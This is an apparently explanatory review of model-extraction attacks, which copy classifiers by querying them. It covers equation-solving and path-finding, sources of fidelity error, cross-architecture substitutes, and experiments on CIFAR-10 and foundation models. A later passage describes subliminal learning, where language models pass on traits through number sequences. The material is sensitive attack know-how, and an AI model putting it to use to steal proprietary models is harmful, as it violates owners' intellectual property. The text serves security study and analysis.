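Hard labels jump at the target's decision boundary, so no continuous function can stay close to them everywhere. A network can still match them outside a strip around the boundary, and the strip can be arbitrarily thin. If few inputs fall inside it, fidelity is close to 100%.

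The theorem guarantees only that a good copy exists. It puts no limit on $m$, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of input features. It also gives no method for finding the right parameters, and doesn't guarantee that training on a few thousand answers will find them. A finite set of answers can't even distinguish the right function from all the wrong ones. For example, a perfect copy could be changed by adding a narrow bump between two of the queried inputs. The new function is still continuous, so some network approximates it too, and both networks fit the recorded answers equally well.

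Decision trees also have this guarantee. With enough leaves, a tree can approximate any continuous function with flat steps, much as the staircase did. A linear classifier has no such guarantee, however many queries the copier makes.

The evidence that mismatched substitutes work in practice therefore comes from experiments. Copies do much better than the bump example suggests, probably because working targets are fairly simple compared with the full range of functions a network could represent, and because training tends to find simple functions that fit the data.

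### Solving for the parameters instead

Attacks that recover a target's exact parameters depend heavily on its architecture. Tramèr and colleagues introduced the best-known kind, *equation-solving*.

The earlier example in which two scores revealed a threshold was an equation-solving attack on a logistic regression with one feature. With two features, the probability $p$ of a "yes" satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1 u + w_2 v + b,$$

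where the left-hand side is called the *log-odds*. Suppose the target has $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$, and the copier knows that it is a logistic regression but not these numbers. Three queries are enough.

| Query $(u, v)$ | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0.622 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.924 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.378 | $-0.5$ | $w_2 + b = -0.5$ |

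Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. With $d$ features, the copier needs $d + 1$ queries, and the inputs don't have to be realistic. Schmidl (2021), in *Approximating Black-Box Deep Neural Networks using Active Learning*, reports that Tramèr's group copied two-class logistic regressions this way with no measurable disagreement. The equations for a neural network with a known architecture and 20 hidden neurons are nonlinear and have no direct solution. The group minimised a loss instead and got above 99.9% agreement with 5,410 queries on average.

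Now suppose the target is really a decision tree. It returns 0.924 if $u > 0.5$. Otherwise it returns 0.378 if $v > 0.5$ and 0.622 if not. The same three queries get the same three probabilities, and the same algebra gives $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$. But the tree has no such parameters, and the recovered formula describes it badly. At $(1, 4)$ the formula gives log-odds of $-1.5$, or a probability of 0.182, which means "no", while the tree returns 0.924, which means "yes".

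Three equations in three unknowns have a solution whenever the queried points don't lie on one line, so finding one is no evidence that the target is a logistic regression. A fourth query would test whether it is. At $(1, 1)$ the formula predicts 0.818 but the tree returns 0.924, so the copier would know that something was wrong, though not what the target was.

Decision trees need a different attack, Tramèr's *path-finding*, which varies one feature at a time to find the thresholds at which an input moves to a different leaf. According to the 2023 survey, it takes tens to hundreds of queries per leaf, and it reproduces a tree perfectly only if the answers let the copier tell all the leaves apart.

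A copier who doesn't know the target's form can train a flexible substitute on the answers. Tramèr's group tried this by using a neural network to copy a target of another type. Schmidl reports that even with 1,000 hidden neurons, the network reached 99.5% accuracy, slightly worse than the attacks that used the correct form. Without knowing the architecture, the copier lost half a percentage point of accuracy and couldn't recover the target's actual parameters.

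### Where the disagreement comes from

When a substitute with a different architecture copies the target poorly, the cause is often the queries or the training rather than the difference in architecture. Learning theory's standard way of dividing up error helps to separate these causes.

Write $D(g)$ for the share of inputs on which a substitute $g$ disagrees with the target, which is one minus its fidelity. Among all the functions the substitute's architecture can compute, let $g^*$ be the one that agrees with the target most often, and let $\hat g$ be one that best fits the recorded answers. Then

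$$D(g) = \underbrace{D(g^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{D(\hat g) - D(g^*)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{D(g) - D(\hat g)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

*Approximation error* comes from the limits of what the architecture can express, and it would remain after unlimited queries and perfect training. *Estimation error* comes from making too few queries to fully determine the target's behaviour. *Optimisation error* arises because training may stop before it finds the parameters that best fit the recorded answers. It can be negative, because parameters that fit the recorded answers less well occasionally fit the target's other answers better.

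In the eight-point example, both the target and the substitute were straight lines, so the approximation error was zero. The substitute also fitted every recorded answer, so all of the disagreement was estimation error.

The smallest example of approximation error uses the function XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose the only input pairs are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and each occurs equally often.

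| $(u, v)$ | Target | Linear substitute, $u + v > 0.5$ | Tree of depth two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | no | no | no |
| $(0, 1)$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $(1, 0)$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $(1, 1)$ | no | **yes** | no |

No linear substitute can match all four answers. To get the two "yes" answers right, it would need $w_2 + b > 0$ and $w_1 + b > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. To get the two "no" answers right, it would need $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. These two sums contradict each other, so the best possible fidelity for a linear substitute is 75%. More queries won't help, because the copier has already queried every possible input.

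A tree of depth two matches all four points by splitting on $u$ and then on $v$, whether the labels came from another tree, a neural network or a person. The substitute does need to be able to express the target's function. If it can't, a copier can sometimes fix that without changing the type of model. For example, if an input conversion adds the product $uv$ as a third feature, the linear rule $u + v - 2uv > 0.5$ also matches all four points.

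A small neural network can also compute XOR. Write $[t]_+$ for $t$ when $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With two hidden neurons, the network can answer "yes" when

$$[u + v]_+ - 2\,[u + v - 1]_+ > 0.5.$$

Training may still fail to find it. If the copier starts from parameters that make both neurons output zero on all four points, small changes to the neurons' weights don't change any answer, so training has no direction in which to move them. The network ends up giving the same answer on all four points, which matches the target on two of them. The architecture and the queries are sufficient here, and the error comes entirely from optimisation.

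Estimation error is easiest to see when the copier has very few answers. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues copied an online service that labels texts as subjective or objective, without knowing what type of model it used, in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (2018). They sent the service tweets and trained a neural network to predict its labels from counts of the 2,000 most common words. With 5,000 labelled tweets for training, the network's labels differed from the service's on about 13% of texts in each class. With only 100, they differed on 33.78% of the texts in one class and 30.77% in the other.

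The group then added 1,007 queries to the 100. Disagreement fell to about 19% in each class when they picked tweets that the current substitute was uncertain about, but stayed near 31% when they picked tweets at random.

These figures look more precise than they are because they are given with decimals. Judging by the percentages, the test set had only 100 texts, 74 in one class and 26 in the other, so choosing the tweets reduced the mismatches from 31 to 19. The 5,000-tweet network also had 60 neurons in each hidden layer, while the others had ten, and the group tested it on different texts. More queries probably explain most of its advantage, but lower approximation error may explain some of it.

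### Copies across model families

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow ran the broadest early test in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). They trained five kinds of target on 50,000 MNIST digits, then trained a neural network and a logistic regression to copy each target using only its labels. They started each copy's training set with 100 pictures and expanded it by the Jacobian-based method described earlier. The table gives the share of test digits on which copy and target agreed, for the version of the method that alternates the sign of the step.

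| Target | Neural-network copy | Logistic-regression copy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.28% | 69.20% |
| Logistic regression | 89.16% | 84.01% |
| Support vector machine | 83.79% | 82.19% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.67% | 71.02% |
| Decision tree | 61.10% | 34.14% |

The neural-network copy had the same architecture as the neural-network target, yet it matched the logistic regression just as well. It also came close to the *nearest-neighbours* classifier, which learns no parameters and labels a picture by looking up the most similar pictures in its training data.

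The logistic-regression copies did best against the two targets with linear boundaries, the logistic regression and the support vector machine, and worse against the rest. Approximation error would produce that pattern, but it can't explain all the disagreement, because a logistic regression can express another logistic regression perfectly and the copy of the logistic regression still disagreed with its target on 16% of digits. Equation-solving would need only 785 queries to copy a ten-digit logistic regression on 784 pixels, given full scores and a known architecture. The labels in this experiment gave less information than full scores, and most of the pictures were small variations on the original hundred.

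Simpler substitutes need fewer queries to reach their best performance, because a less flexible model has fewer possibilities to rule out. In the plain version of the method, the logistic-regression copies stopped improving after about 1,600 queries, sooner than the neural networks did. The drawback is that a simpler model's best performance is also lower.

Neither kind of copy matched the decision tree well. Papernot and colleagues suggest this could be because a tree's output doesn't change smoothly with its input. That can't be a sufficient reason, since the same is true of the nearest-neighbours classifier, which the neural network matched on 86% of digits. A better explanation may be that the method makes new pictures by changing the value of every pixel. A tree that tests single pixels against thresholds can change its answer in response, even when the changes have little to do with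 the shape of the digit.

The group's worst results came from using support vector machines as the copies. These matched 79.80% of the labels from a support vector machine but only about 12% of those from the neural network and the logistic regression, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Approximation error can't explain the failure on the logistic regression, because a linear support vector machine and a logistic regression both give each digit a linear score and choose the highest, so either can reproduce the other's labels exactly. The cause there must be the queries or the training. The group had used a different rule to make new pictures for these copies, and they recommended that others try alternatives.

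Papernot and colleagues also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing what method either service used. After 800 queries to Amazon's model, pictures altered to fool a logistic-regression copy also fooled the original 96.19% of the time, compared with 87.44% for a neural-network copy. Amazon's model turned out to be a logistic regression, so the copy with the matching architecture needed fewer queries to work well. After 6,400 queries the neural-network copy had caught up, at 96.78% against 96.43%. Google had never disclosed its method, but its model misclassified 88.94% of the altered pictures after 800 queries.

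An earlier experiment by Shi's group on news articles, which Schmidl summarises, tried copying in both directions. With 859 labelled articles, a neural network disagreed with a naive Bayes classifier on 2.10% of test articles and with a support vector machine on 2.56%. (*Naive Bayes* combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent.) Neither of the simpler models successfully copied the neural network. Schmidl reasonably connects this to universal approximation, since a flexible model can imitate a rigid one more easily than the reverse. But support vector machines also failed to copy a logistic regression, so expressiveness may not explain every such failure.

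### What may not carry over

A copy with a different architecture can have 100% fidelity on the test inputs and little else in common with its target.

The parameters don't carry over. A decision tree has thresholds where a neural network has weights, and no rule translates one into the other. *Internal features*, the intermediate quantities a model calculates on the way to its answer, don't carry over either. The XOR network above adds $u$ and $v$, and the tree never does, though both give the right answer at all four points. Studying the tree would therefore give someone the wrong idea of how the network works.

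The two models can also behave differently on inputs that the copier never queried. At $(2, 0)$, the network calculates $2 - 2 = 0$ and outputs "no". A tree with both thresholds at 0.5 outputs "yes", because $u$ is above its threshold and $v$ is below. The four recorded answers don't cover $(2, 0)$, so each model's architecture influences how it extends them to that input.

Real classifiers behave similarly on altered pictures. Papernot and colleagues trained several types of model separately on the same digits, then altered pictures to fool each one. Pictures that fooled a logistic regression also fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. The neural network misread at most 38.27% of the altered pictures, whichever model they were made for. A substitute trained to copy the target, using queries near its boundary, should do better than these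 separately trained models. Still, models that agree on most ordinary digits can disagree on unusual ones.

Language models can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called *subliminal learning*. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. They found the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, with the same pre-trained weights, but not when the base models were different.

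This is consistent with the claim that the answers carry no trace of how the target computed them, because the training pairs would be the same list of numbers for any student. Students with different base models generalise differently from those pairs. One hypothesis, from Zur and colleagues, is that words and numbers become entangled inside a model, so that making one more likely also makes certain unrelated ones more likely. These entanglements would depend on the base weights, so only a student with the teacher's base weights would share them.

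Later work found the effect fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 number sequences per student. They trained most students with LoRA, a method that freezes the base weights and learns a small correction to them, whose *rank* sets how much it can express. The effect was strongest at middling ranks, with the best rank depending on the animal, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Preferences for some animals, such as the dolphin, never transferred, and no preferences transferred with Llama 3.1.

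It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at the best rank when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, and their evidence is good for the open models they tested. Cloud's group had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through the company's own service. OpenAI doesn't say how that service adjusts the weights, so it's unclear whether LoRA explains those results too. A substitute that shares the target's base model might therefore pick up a habit that none of the queries covered, but the copier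 could hardly count on it.

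## Which substitutes come closest to their targets in experiments?

A substitute can have almost any architecture, but some match their targets much better than others. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues and in others, the match depended more on pre-training and on the pictures the copier sent than on the substitute's size. For years the usual advice was to choose a substitute at least as complex as the target. Oliynyk and colleagues repeated this in their 2023 survey as a finding of several recent papers, and wrote that it held for language models too. Two years later they tested the advice and largely rejected it.

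### Should the copy be at least as complex as its target?

The advice goes back at least to *PRADA* (2018), in which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues trained handwritten-digit classifiers at five levels of complexity and tried to copy each one with simpler and more complex substitutes. They used the same training method throughout and expanded the query set over seven rounds by altering pictures. The copies agreed with their targets most often when they were at least as complex as the targets. One explanation from learning theory is that a classifier that is too simple can't perfectly reproduce a more complex one, just as no linear substitute could match XOR.

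But this explanation is about the function the target has learned, which may be much simpler than its architecture allows. A network with a million neurons might have learned only "yes if $u > 5$", which a single neuron could copy. Oliynyk and colleagues raise this objection in *Attackers Can Do Better*, noting that an owner may choose a network far larger than the task needs. Most of the more than ten papers they found on the question supported the older rule, but a few reported that more complex substitutes did worse.

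Their own test targeted three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels. They trained two from scratch. SimpleNet, with about 5 million parameters, reached 91.76% accuracy, and ResNet-34, with about 21 million, reached 93.61%. The third, another ResNet-34, started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet and reached 97.14%. They attacked each target in 180 configurations, varying the substitute's architecture, the source of the pictures, the number of queries (from 1,000 to 45,000) and the way of choosing them.

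The table gives fidelity on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures when the copier sent randomly chosen original data.

| Substitute | Queries | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 1,000 | 50.39% | 51.01% | 48.16% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | 1,000 | 81.31% | 82.50% | 82.68% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 1,000 | 80.01% | 78.74% | 81.79% |
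| SimpleNet, from scratch | 45,000 | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | 45,000 | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 45,000 | 91.95% | 93.50% | 96.84% |

Under the older rule, SimpleNet should copy another SimpleNet better than it copies a network four times its size. But with 45,000 queries, it copied the larger network slightly better (91.41%) than it copied another SimpleNet (90.61%).

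A larger copy wasn't always better either. With only 1,000 queries, ResNet-18, which has about half the parameters of ResNet-34, gave the closer copy of all three targets. By 5,000 queries, ResNet-34 was the closer copy of the pre-trained target, but for the other two targets the networks were still about equally close at 20,000. This fits the earlier finding by Papernot's group that simpler substitutes need fewer queries to reach their best performance.

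SimpleNet's poor results are harder to interpret because it was the only substitute trained from scratch. It trailed ResNet-18 by more than 30 points at 1,000 queries. That gap could come from its size, its design or its lack of pre-training, and the group didn't train a ResNet from scratch or pre-train SimpleNet to find out which. The lack of pre-training seems the most likely cause, since pre-training gives a substitute a head start. Only the comparison between the two ResNets isolates the effect of size.

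Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the substitute's complexity should be matched to the copier's data rather than to the target, so a larger network helps when the copier has more pictures or harder ones. Their detailed results give this some support. Across the three targets and five query budgets, the smaller ResNet-18 beat ResNet-34 in 8 of 15 comparisons with original data, but in only 4 of 15 with CINIC-10, whose pictures they consider harder.

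The target seems to matter just as much, though. Across all three sources of pictures, ResNet-18 won 8 of 15 comparisons when the target was SimpleNet, 8 of 15 when it was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and 4 of 15 when it was the pre-trained ResNet-34. The two ResNet-34 targets have the same architecture, so the difference between them can't be due to architectural complexity. Many of the margins are below one percentage point, so these counts are only a rough guide.

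### Which pictures give the closest copy?

The source of the pictures affected fidelity more than the choice between the two ResNets did. A ResNet-18 copy of the pre-trained target, trained on 45,000 answers, had a fidelity of 95.44% with original data, 91.76% with problem-domain data from CINIC-10, and 74.00% with artificial data. The order was the same for the other two targets.

The researchers made the artificial pictures with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, using prompts such as "swan photo". They changed some prompts to get more variety. The prompt "airplane" always produced the same type of aircraft in flight, so they used "plane", which also produced aircraft on the ground. "Bird photo" gave birds of the same size and colour, so they listed about thirty kinds of bird. A copier using this method would need to know what the target's classes mean.

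A copier who relied on artificial pictures could also greatly overestimate how often the copy agrees with its target. The copy agreed with the pre-trained target on 97.50% of the artificial pictures kept aside for testing, but on only 74.00% of real CIFAR-10 pictures. With CINIC-10, the copier would instead underestimate agreement, which was 83.48% on the pictures kept aside and 91.76% on CIFAR-10. Testing a copy on spare queries is therefore reliable only if those queries resemble the inputs it will receive in use.

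Oliynyk and colleagues attribute both errors to complexity. They argue that a copier whose pictures are harder than the original ones underestimates the copy, and one whose pictures are easier overestimates it. They also conclude that harder problem-domain data makes better copies than easier data. This is plausible, but they tested only one dataset of each kind and judged the datasets' difficulty partly from the same scores. CINIC-10 also consists of real photographs, and realism may matter more than difficulty.

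Sending more artificial pictures didn't reliably raise fidelity. Against the pre-trained target, fidelity fell from 72.14% with 5,000 queries to 69.16% with 20,000, then rose to 74.00% with 45,000. Choosing the pictures by active learning worked better, giving 75.61% with 10,000 queries. But with only 1,000 or 5,000 queries, active learning lowered fidelity in three of six cases. The researchers suspect that with so few queries, the first batch was too small for the substitute to learn which pictures were worth sending.

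A copier can also learn from pictures it never sends to the target. Jagielski and colleagues gave their copier all the target's training pictures without the labels, and had the target label only a few. They used *MixMatch*, a method that also trains the substitute on its own guesses for the unlabelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, MixMatch produced a copy with 88.79% fidelity from 250 queries, slightly better than the 87.37% that ordinary training reached with 4,000. With 4,000 queries, MixMatch reached 93.99%.

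The comparison shows how much the training method can matter when queries are scarce. But the copier had pictures from exactly the right distribution, which few outsiders would have, and received the target's confidence scores as well as its labels. It's unclear how much of the advantage would remain with unrelated photographs.

### Why are mistakes harder to copy?

Even the best copies in these experiments reproduced the target's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues separate the two using *joint accuracy*, the share of test pictures that both models label correctly. If the target has accuracy $a$, joint accuracy is $J$ and fidelity is $F$, then

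$$\text{correct answers copied} = \frac{J}{a}, \qquad \text{mistakes copied} = \frac{F - J}{1 - a}.$$

When the target and the copy were both SimpleNet models, the target labelled 9,176 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly ($a = 91.76\%$). The copy also got 94.83% of those right, which is 8,702 pictures ($J = 87.02\%$ of the test set). The two models gave the same label to 9,061 pictures ($F = 90.61\%$), including 359 that both got wrong. The copy therefore repeated 43.57% of the target's 824 mistakes.

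One reason for the gap is that the copier can learn a correct answer from many similar pictures. If the target correctly labels thousands of ordinary dog pictures, the copy will probably label the next one correctly too. But the target's mistake on one oddly lit dog may depend on details of its decision boundary that none of the queries revealed.

A copy also can't repeat the target's mistake on a picture it gets right, and a strong copy gets many of them right. The same formula gives the share of each target's mistakes that the other copies repeated, again with 45,000 original pictures.

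| Substitute | SimpleNet target (824 mistakes) | ResNet-34 target, from scratch (639 mistakes) | ResNet-34 target, pre-trained (286 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 43.6% | 48.0% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | 22.7% | 29.9% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 19.4% | 21.1% | 51.4% |

The ResNet-34 copy repeated only 19.4% of SimpleNet's mistakes because it labelled 72% of those pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 96.29%, compared with SimpleNet's 91.76%. When the target was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the copy also scored higher, with 96.67% compared with 93.61%, but it did not beat the pre-trained ResNet-34. The copies that beat their targets had the advantage of pre-training, which the targets lacked. Scattered wrong labels also do limited harm when most similar pictures are labelled correctly. Such a copy is a less faithful imitation than one that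 repeats the target's mistakes, but it is better than the original for someone who wants a working classifier.

Oliynyk's group speculates that mistakes transfer better when target and copy are both trained from scratch or both pre-trained. The ResNet copies fit this, since they repeated far more of the pre-trained target's mistakes than of the SimpleNet target's. The SimpleNet copies don't, since they repeated about the same share of each target's mistakes. The group thought the SimpleNet copies captured the pre-trained target's mistakes less well, because joint accuracy was higher against that target while fidelity was lower. But a target that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer to share, even if the copy repeats the same proportion. The SimpleNet copies did match a smaller share of the pre-trained target's correct answers, probably because those included harder pictures.

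The evidence for matching the training method was stronger when the copier used artificial data. With 45,000 artificial pictures, a SimpleNet copy matched each of the two targets trained from scratch about 68% of the time, but matched the pre-trained target only 51% of the time.

### Sharing an answer without copying it

Two classifiers can make the same mistake without one learning it from the other. Any classifier trained on similar pictures may mislabel a blurred cat that looks like a dog. The 43.57% figure therefore measures how many mistakes the models shared, and probably overstates how many the copy learned from the target. A fair comparison would need a classifier trained on the same pictures with their true labels.

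Jagielski and colleagues included such a control in a larger experiment. Their target, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, sorted photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained one network on the target's scores for about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and an identical network on the pictures' own labels. By a lenient measure based on the five highest-scoring classes, the network trained on scores matched the target 96.24% of the time, and the one trained on labels matched it 95.11%.

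The target's answers therefore added only about one percentage point of fidelity. The gain may be small partly because the measure is lenient and both networks already scored near the maximum. With a tenth of the pictures, the gain was 1.4 points. High fidelity can evidently come mostly from good pictures and a well-understood task.

### Does the target's accuracy limit fidelity?

Because mistakes are hard to copy, a target that makes fewer of them should be easier to match. In experiments with matching architectures, Oliynyk and colleagues measured fidelity at 45,000 queries as 90.61% for a target with 91.76% accuracy, 93.50% for one with 93.61%, and 96.84% for one with 97.14%. Fidelity rose with the target's accuracy and never exceeded it. They describe accuracy as a limiting factor, or bottleneck, on fidelity.

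As a strict limit, this is wrong. A perfect copy has 100% fidelity however inaccurate its target. Fidelity exceeds the target's accuracy whenever the mistakes that the copy repeats outnumber the correct answers that it misses:

$$F > a \quad \text{exactly when} \quad F - J > a - J.$$

The ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet, for example, had a fidelity of 91.95%, just above the target's accuracy of 91.76%. It repeated 160 of the target's mistakes and failed to match 141 of its correct answers, a difference of only 19 pictures. The group's comparison with earlier work includes another case, in which Pape and colleagues copied a target with 93.70% accuracy and reached 94.09% fidelity.

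The weaker claim, that more accurate targets tend to be easier to copy, has better support. Two targets had the same architecture, and every ResNet copy trained on 45,000 original or CINIC-10 pictures matched the more accurate one more closely. But the tendency reversed with artificial data, where the ResNet-18 copy reached 78.78% fidelity against SimpleNet and only 74.00% against the pre-trained ResNet-34, the most accurate target.

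The researchers found this surprising. One possible explanation is that the pre-trained target labelled 96.78% of the artificial test pictures as the prompts intended. If a copier asks for a picture of a swan and the target labels it "bird", the copier learns little. SimpleNet's labels differed from the prompts more often, and the copier may have learned more about SimpleNet's boundaries from those unexpected answers.

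### How much do the copies depend on chance?

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two slightly different classifiers, because the parameters start at random values and the examples come in random order. Graphics processors can also perform the same calculations slightly differently on each run. If these differences affect an answer, a copier can't be sure of reproducing it from the training data alone.

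Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. They trained copies from the same labelled data, sometimes reusing the target's starting values and order of examples, and ran each version ten times. The targets and copies were about 90% accurate.

| Test inputs | Fidelity with the target's starting values and order | Fidelity with different ones |
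|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Uniform random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Even when the processor was the only remaining source of variation, the copies disagreed with the target on more than 6% of ordinary pictures. Changing the starting values and the training order made little difference on those pictures, but it mattered more on inputs unlike the training data. Fidelity was easiest to achieve on typical examples of each class. That fits the later finding about mistakes, since a classifier is more likely to be wrong about unusual pictures, and chance also affects its answers to them more.

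The group concluded that a copier with the target's exact training set couldn't exceed about 93.4% fidelity. That limit is reasonable for their experiment but isn't general, since copies of the pre-trained ResNet-34 later reached 96.84% on another dataset. It also doesn't apply to every copier on the dataset the group used, because a copier could train many copies and use their most common answer. If the target is one more run of the same training process, the earlier inequality for random answers puts the best possible expected fidelity between 93.4% and $\sqrt{0.934} \approx 96.6\%$. Querying the target on more pictures could raise fidelity further, because the new answers would carry information about that particular run.

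Jagielski's group also cited a theoretical result that many standard training methods, when learning a deep network with random weights, need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. A trained classifier is far from random, so the result mainly shows that training can't copy every network efficiently.

They therefore switched from training a substitute to calculating the target's weights. Their attack works on networks with one hidden layer whose neurons output zero for negative sums. Each neuron adds a bend to the network's output at the point where the neuron's sum changes sign. For example, if a one-input network returns $3\,[2x - 4]_+$, its output is flat up to $x = 2$ and then rises by 6 for each unit of $x$. An attacker who finds the bend and measures the two slopes can write down $6\,[x - 2]_+$, which is the same function with different parameters.

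With many inputs, the attack searches along lines for the bends and measures how the slope changes in every direction. This gives each hidden neuron's weights up to scale and sign. Another step determines the signs, and ordinary least squares gives the output layer. The method copied two-layer networks more faithfully than training did, but it needs raw scores to 64-bit precision, which services that return only labels, or scores to two decimals, don't provide.

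### When target and copy share their pre-training

Many owners build a classifier by downloading a *foundation model*, a large model pre-trained on a broad collection of data, and adapting it to their task. A copier can download the same model. Raj and Varma (2025) asked in *Examining the Threat Landscape* whether this makes the owner's classifier easier to copy.

The targets included ResNets pre-trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and *vision transformers* (ViTs), a newer kind of image network, pre-trained on 14 million. The first set of experiments built each target by *linear probing*, which freezes a pre-trained network and trains only a new last layer. The copier used ViT-L/16, the largest of these networks, with 303 million parameters, and also trained only its last layer. It sent the target 5,000 ImageNet pictures and received labels.

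On CIFAR-10, the copy agreed with a ViT-L/16 target on 94.28% of test pictures but with a ResNet-18 target on only 73.20%. Raj and Varma conclude that foundation models are more vulnerable to copying. They argue that most of the processing happens in the pre-trained layers, which the copier already has, so the copy only has to learn the last layer. In support, they found that the larger ViTs clearly separated the ten CIFAR-10 classes even before being trained on that dataset.

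However, the two targets also differed in accuracy. With linear probing, the ViT reached 97.61% and the ResNet only 80.74%. The accuracies were closer in Raj and Varma's second set of experiments, in which the owner trained all the target's layers.

| CIFAR-10 target | Accuracy, last layer trained | Agreement with copy | Accuracy, all layers trained | Agreement with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74% | 73.20% | 96.54% | 90.89% |
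| ResNet-34 | 81.96% | 77.85% | 97.41% | 93.96% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.38% | 82.31% | 98.33% | 94.01% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12% | 91.10% | 98.33% | 91.06% |

When the owner trained all the layers, the gap between ResNets and ViTs nearly disappeared. The copy's agreement with the ResNet-18 target rose by almost 18 points, even though the architecture, pre-training and copier stayed the same. The target's higher accuracy is the obvious explanation, and it fits the tendency Oliynyk's group found. The main CIFAR-10 comparison is therefore weak evidence that foundation models are inherently easier to copy.

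Results on harder tasks support the claim more strongly, but not consistently. For a classifier of 67 kinds of indoor scene with all layers trained, the copy agreed with the ViT targets 54% to 56% of the time and with the ResNets 41% to 49%. For 256 kinds of object, it matched ViT-B/16 on 57% of pictures and ResNet-50 on 60%, even though the ViT was more accurate.

The best evidence that shared pre-training helps comes from a comparison with a fixed architecture. Raj and Varma used ViT-B/16 as both target and copy for the indoor scenes and started both models from the same pre-trained weights. Agreement was 51.49% when the weights came from training on labelled ImageNet pictures and 69.70% when they came from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions. The targets were 82.76% and 83.58% accurate, respectively, so their accuracy can't explain the 18-point gap in agreement.

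Starting from a strong pre-trained network helped more than knowing the target's architecture. On the 256 kinds of object, a ResNet-18 copy of a ResNet-18 target reached 25.27% agreement, while a copy built on the larger ViT-L/16 reached 46.23% with the same target.

These copies could also be more accurate than their targets. A ViT-L/16 copy of a ResNet-34 reached 88.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the target's 81.96%, but agreed with the target on only 77.85% of pictures. That low agreement would do little to reassure an owner who mainly worries about a competitor, since the copy is the better classifier.

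Oliynyk and colleagues mention two earlier findings on pre-training. One group found that targets trained from scratch were harder to copy, but it used only pre-trained substitutes. Another found that copies did much worse without pre-training, but the pre-training data overlapped with the target's training data. In both studies, the apparent advantage of pre-training may therefore have depended on a particular match between the target and the copy rather than on pre-training in general.

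### How far can the results be compared?

The copy with the highest fidelity, 96.84%, had 45,000 of the most suitable pictures possible, strong pre-training and an unusually accurate target. A copy that reached 80% fidelity with none of those advantages might be the greater achievement.

In their 2025 review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues propose comparing attacks only when the attackers start with the same knowledge. They sort attacks by four kinds of query data, three kinds of answer and whether the substitute has the same architecture as the target, which gives 24 categories. No category contains more than 11 papers, a quarter contain none, and more than half contain three or fewer.

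Even papers in the same category may not be comparable, because the categories leave out pre-training. The reviewers omitted it because too few papers reported it. Only 7 of the 47 stated whether the target was pre-trained, and only 18 stated whether the substitute was. Given how much pre-training affected the results above, it could account for many apparent differences between methods.

The same terms can also describe copiers that use different data. Some researchers use "original data" only for the target's own training pictures, while others include any pictures from the same distribution. Some call an attack "data-free" only if it uses no real data at any stage, while others include attacks that train the substitute on pictures from a generator that was itself trained on real ones. The Stable Diffusion experiment counts as data-free under the looser definition, even though the generator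 had learned from real pictures before the attack began.

Results are also hard to compare because none of the three standard measures appears in every paper. Accuracy is the most common, but it means little without the target's accuracy. Transferability is the hardest to compare, because the 12 papers that the reviewers tabulated used different methods of altering pictures and allowed changes ranging in size from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger changes generally make it easier to fool both models.

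A copy can also rank high on one measure and low on another. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues altered pictures with DeepFool, which looks for very small changes that flip a classifier's answer. Only 0% to 16% of the pictures that fooled their copies also fooled the targets. The researchers suspect the changes were too small to fool the targets too, and think larger ones would probably have given better scores.

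The 47 papers cover a narrow range of tasks. All but 2 used CIFAR-10 or one of the two MNIST collections, and only 8 used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. None tested vision transformers, a gap that Raj and Varma's experiments fill. Methods that work on digits can fail on photographs, as the earlier experiments with random noise showed, and those that work on photographs in ten classes may likewise fail on harder tasks.

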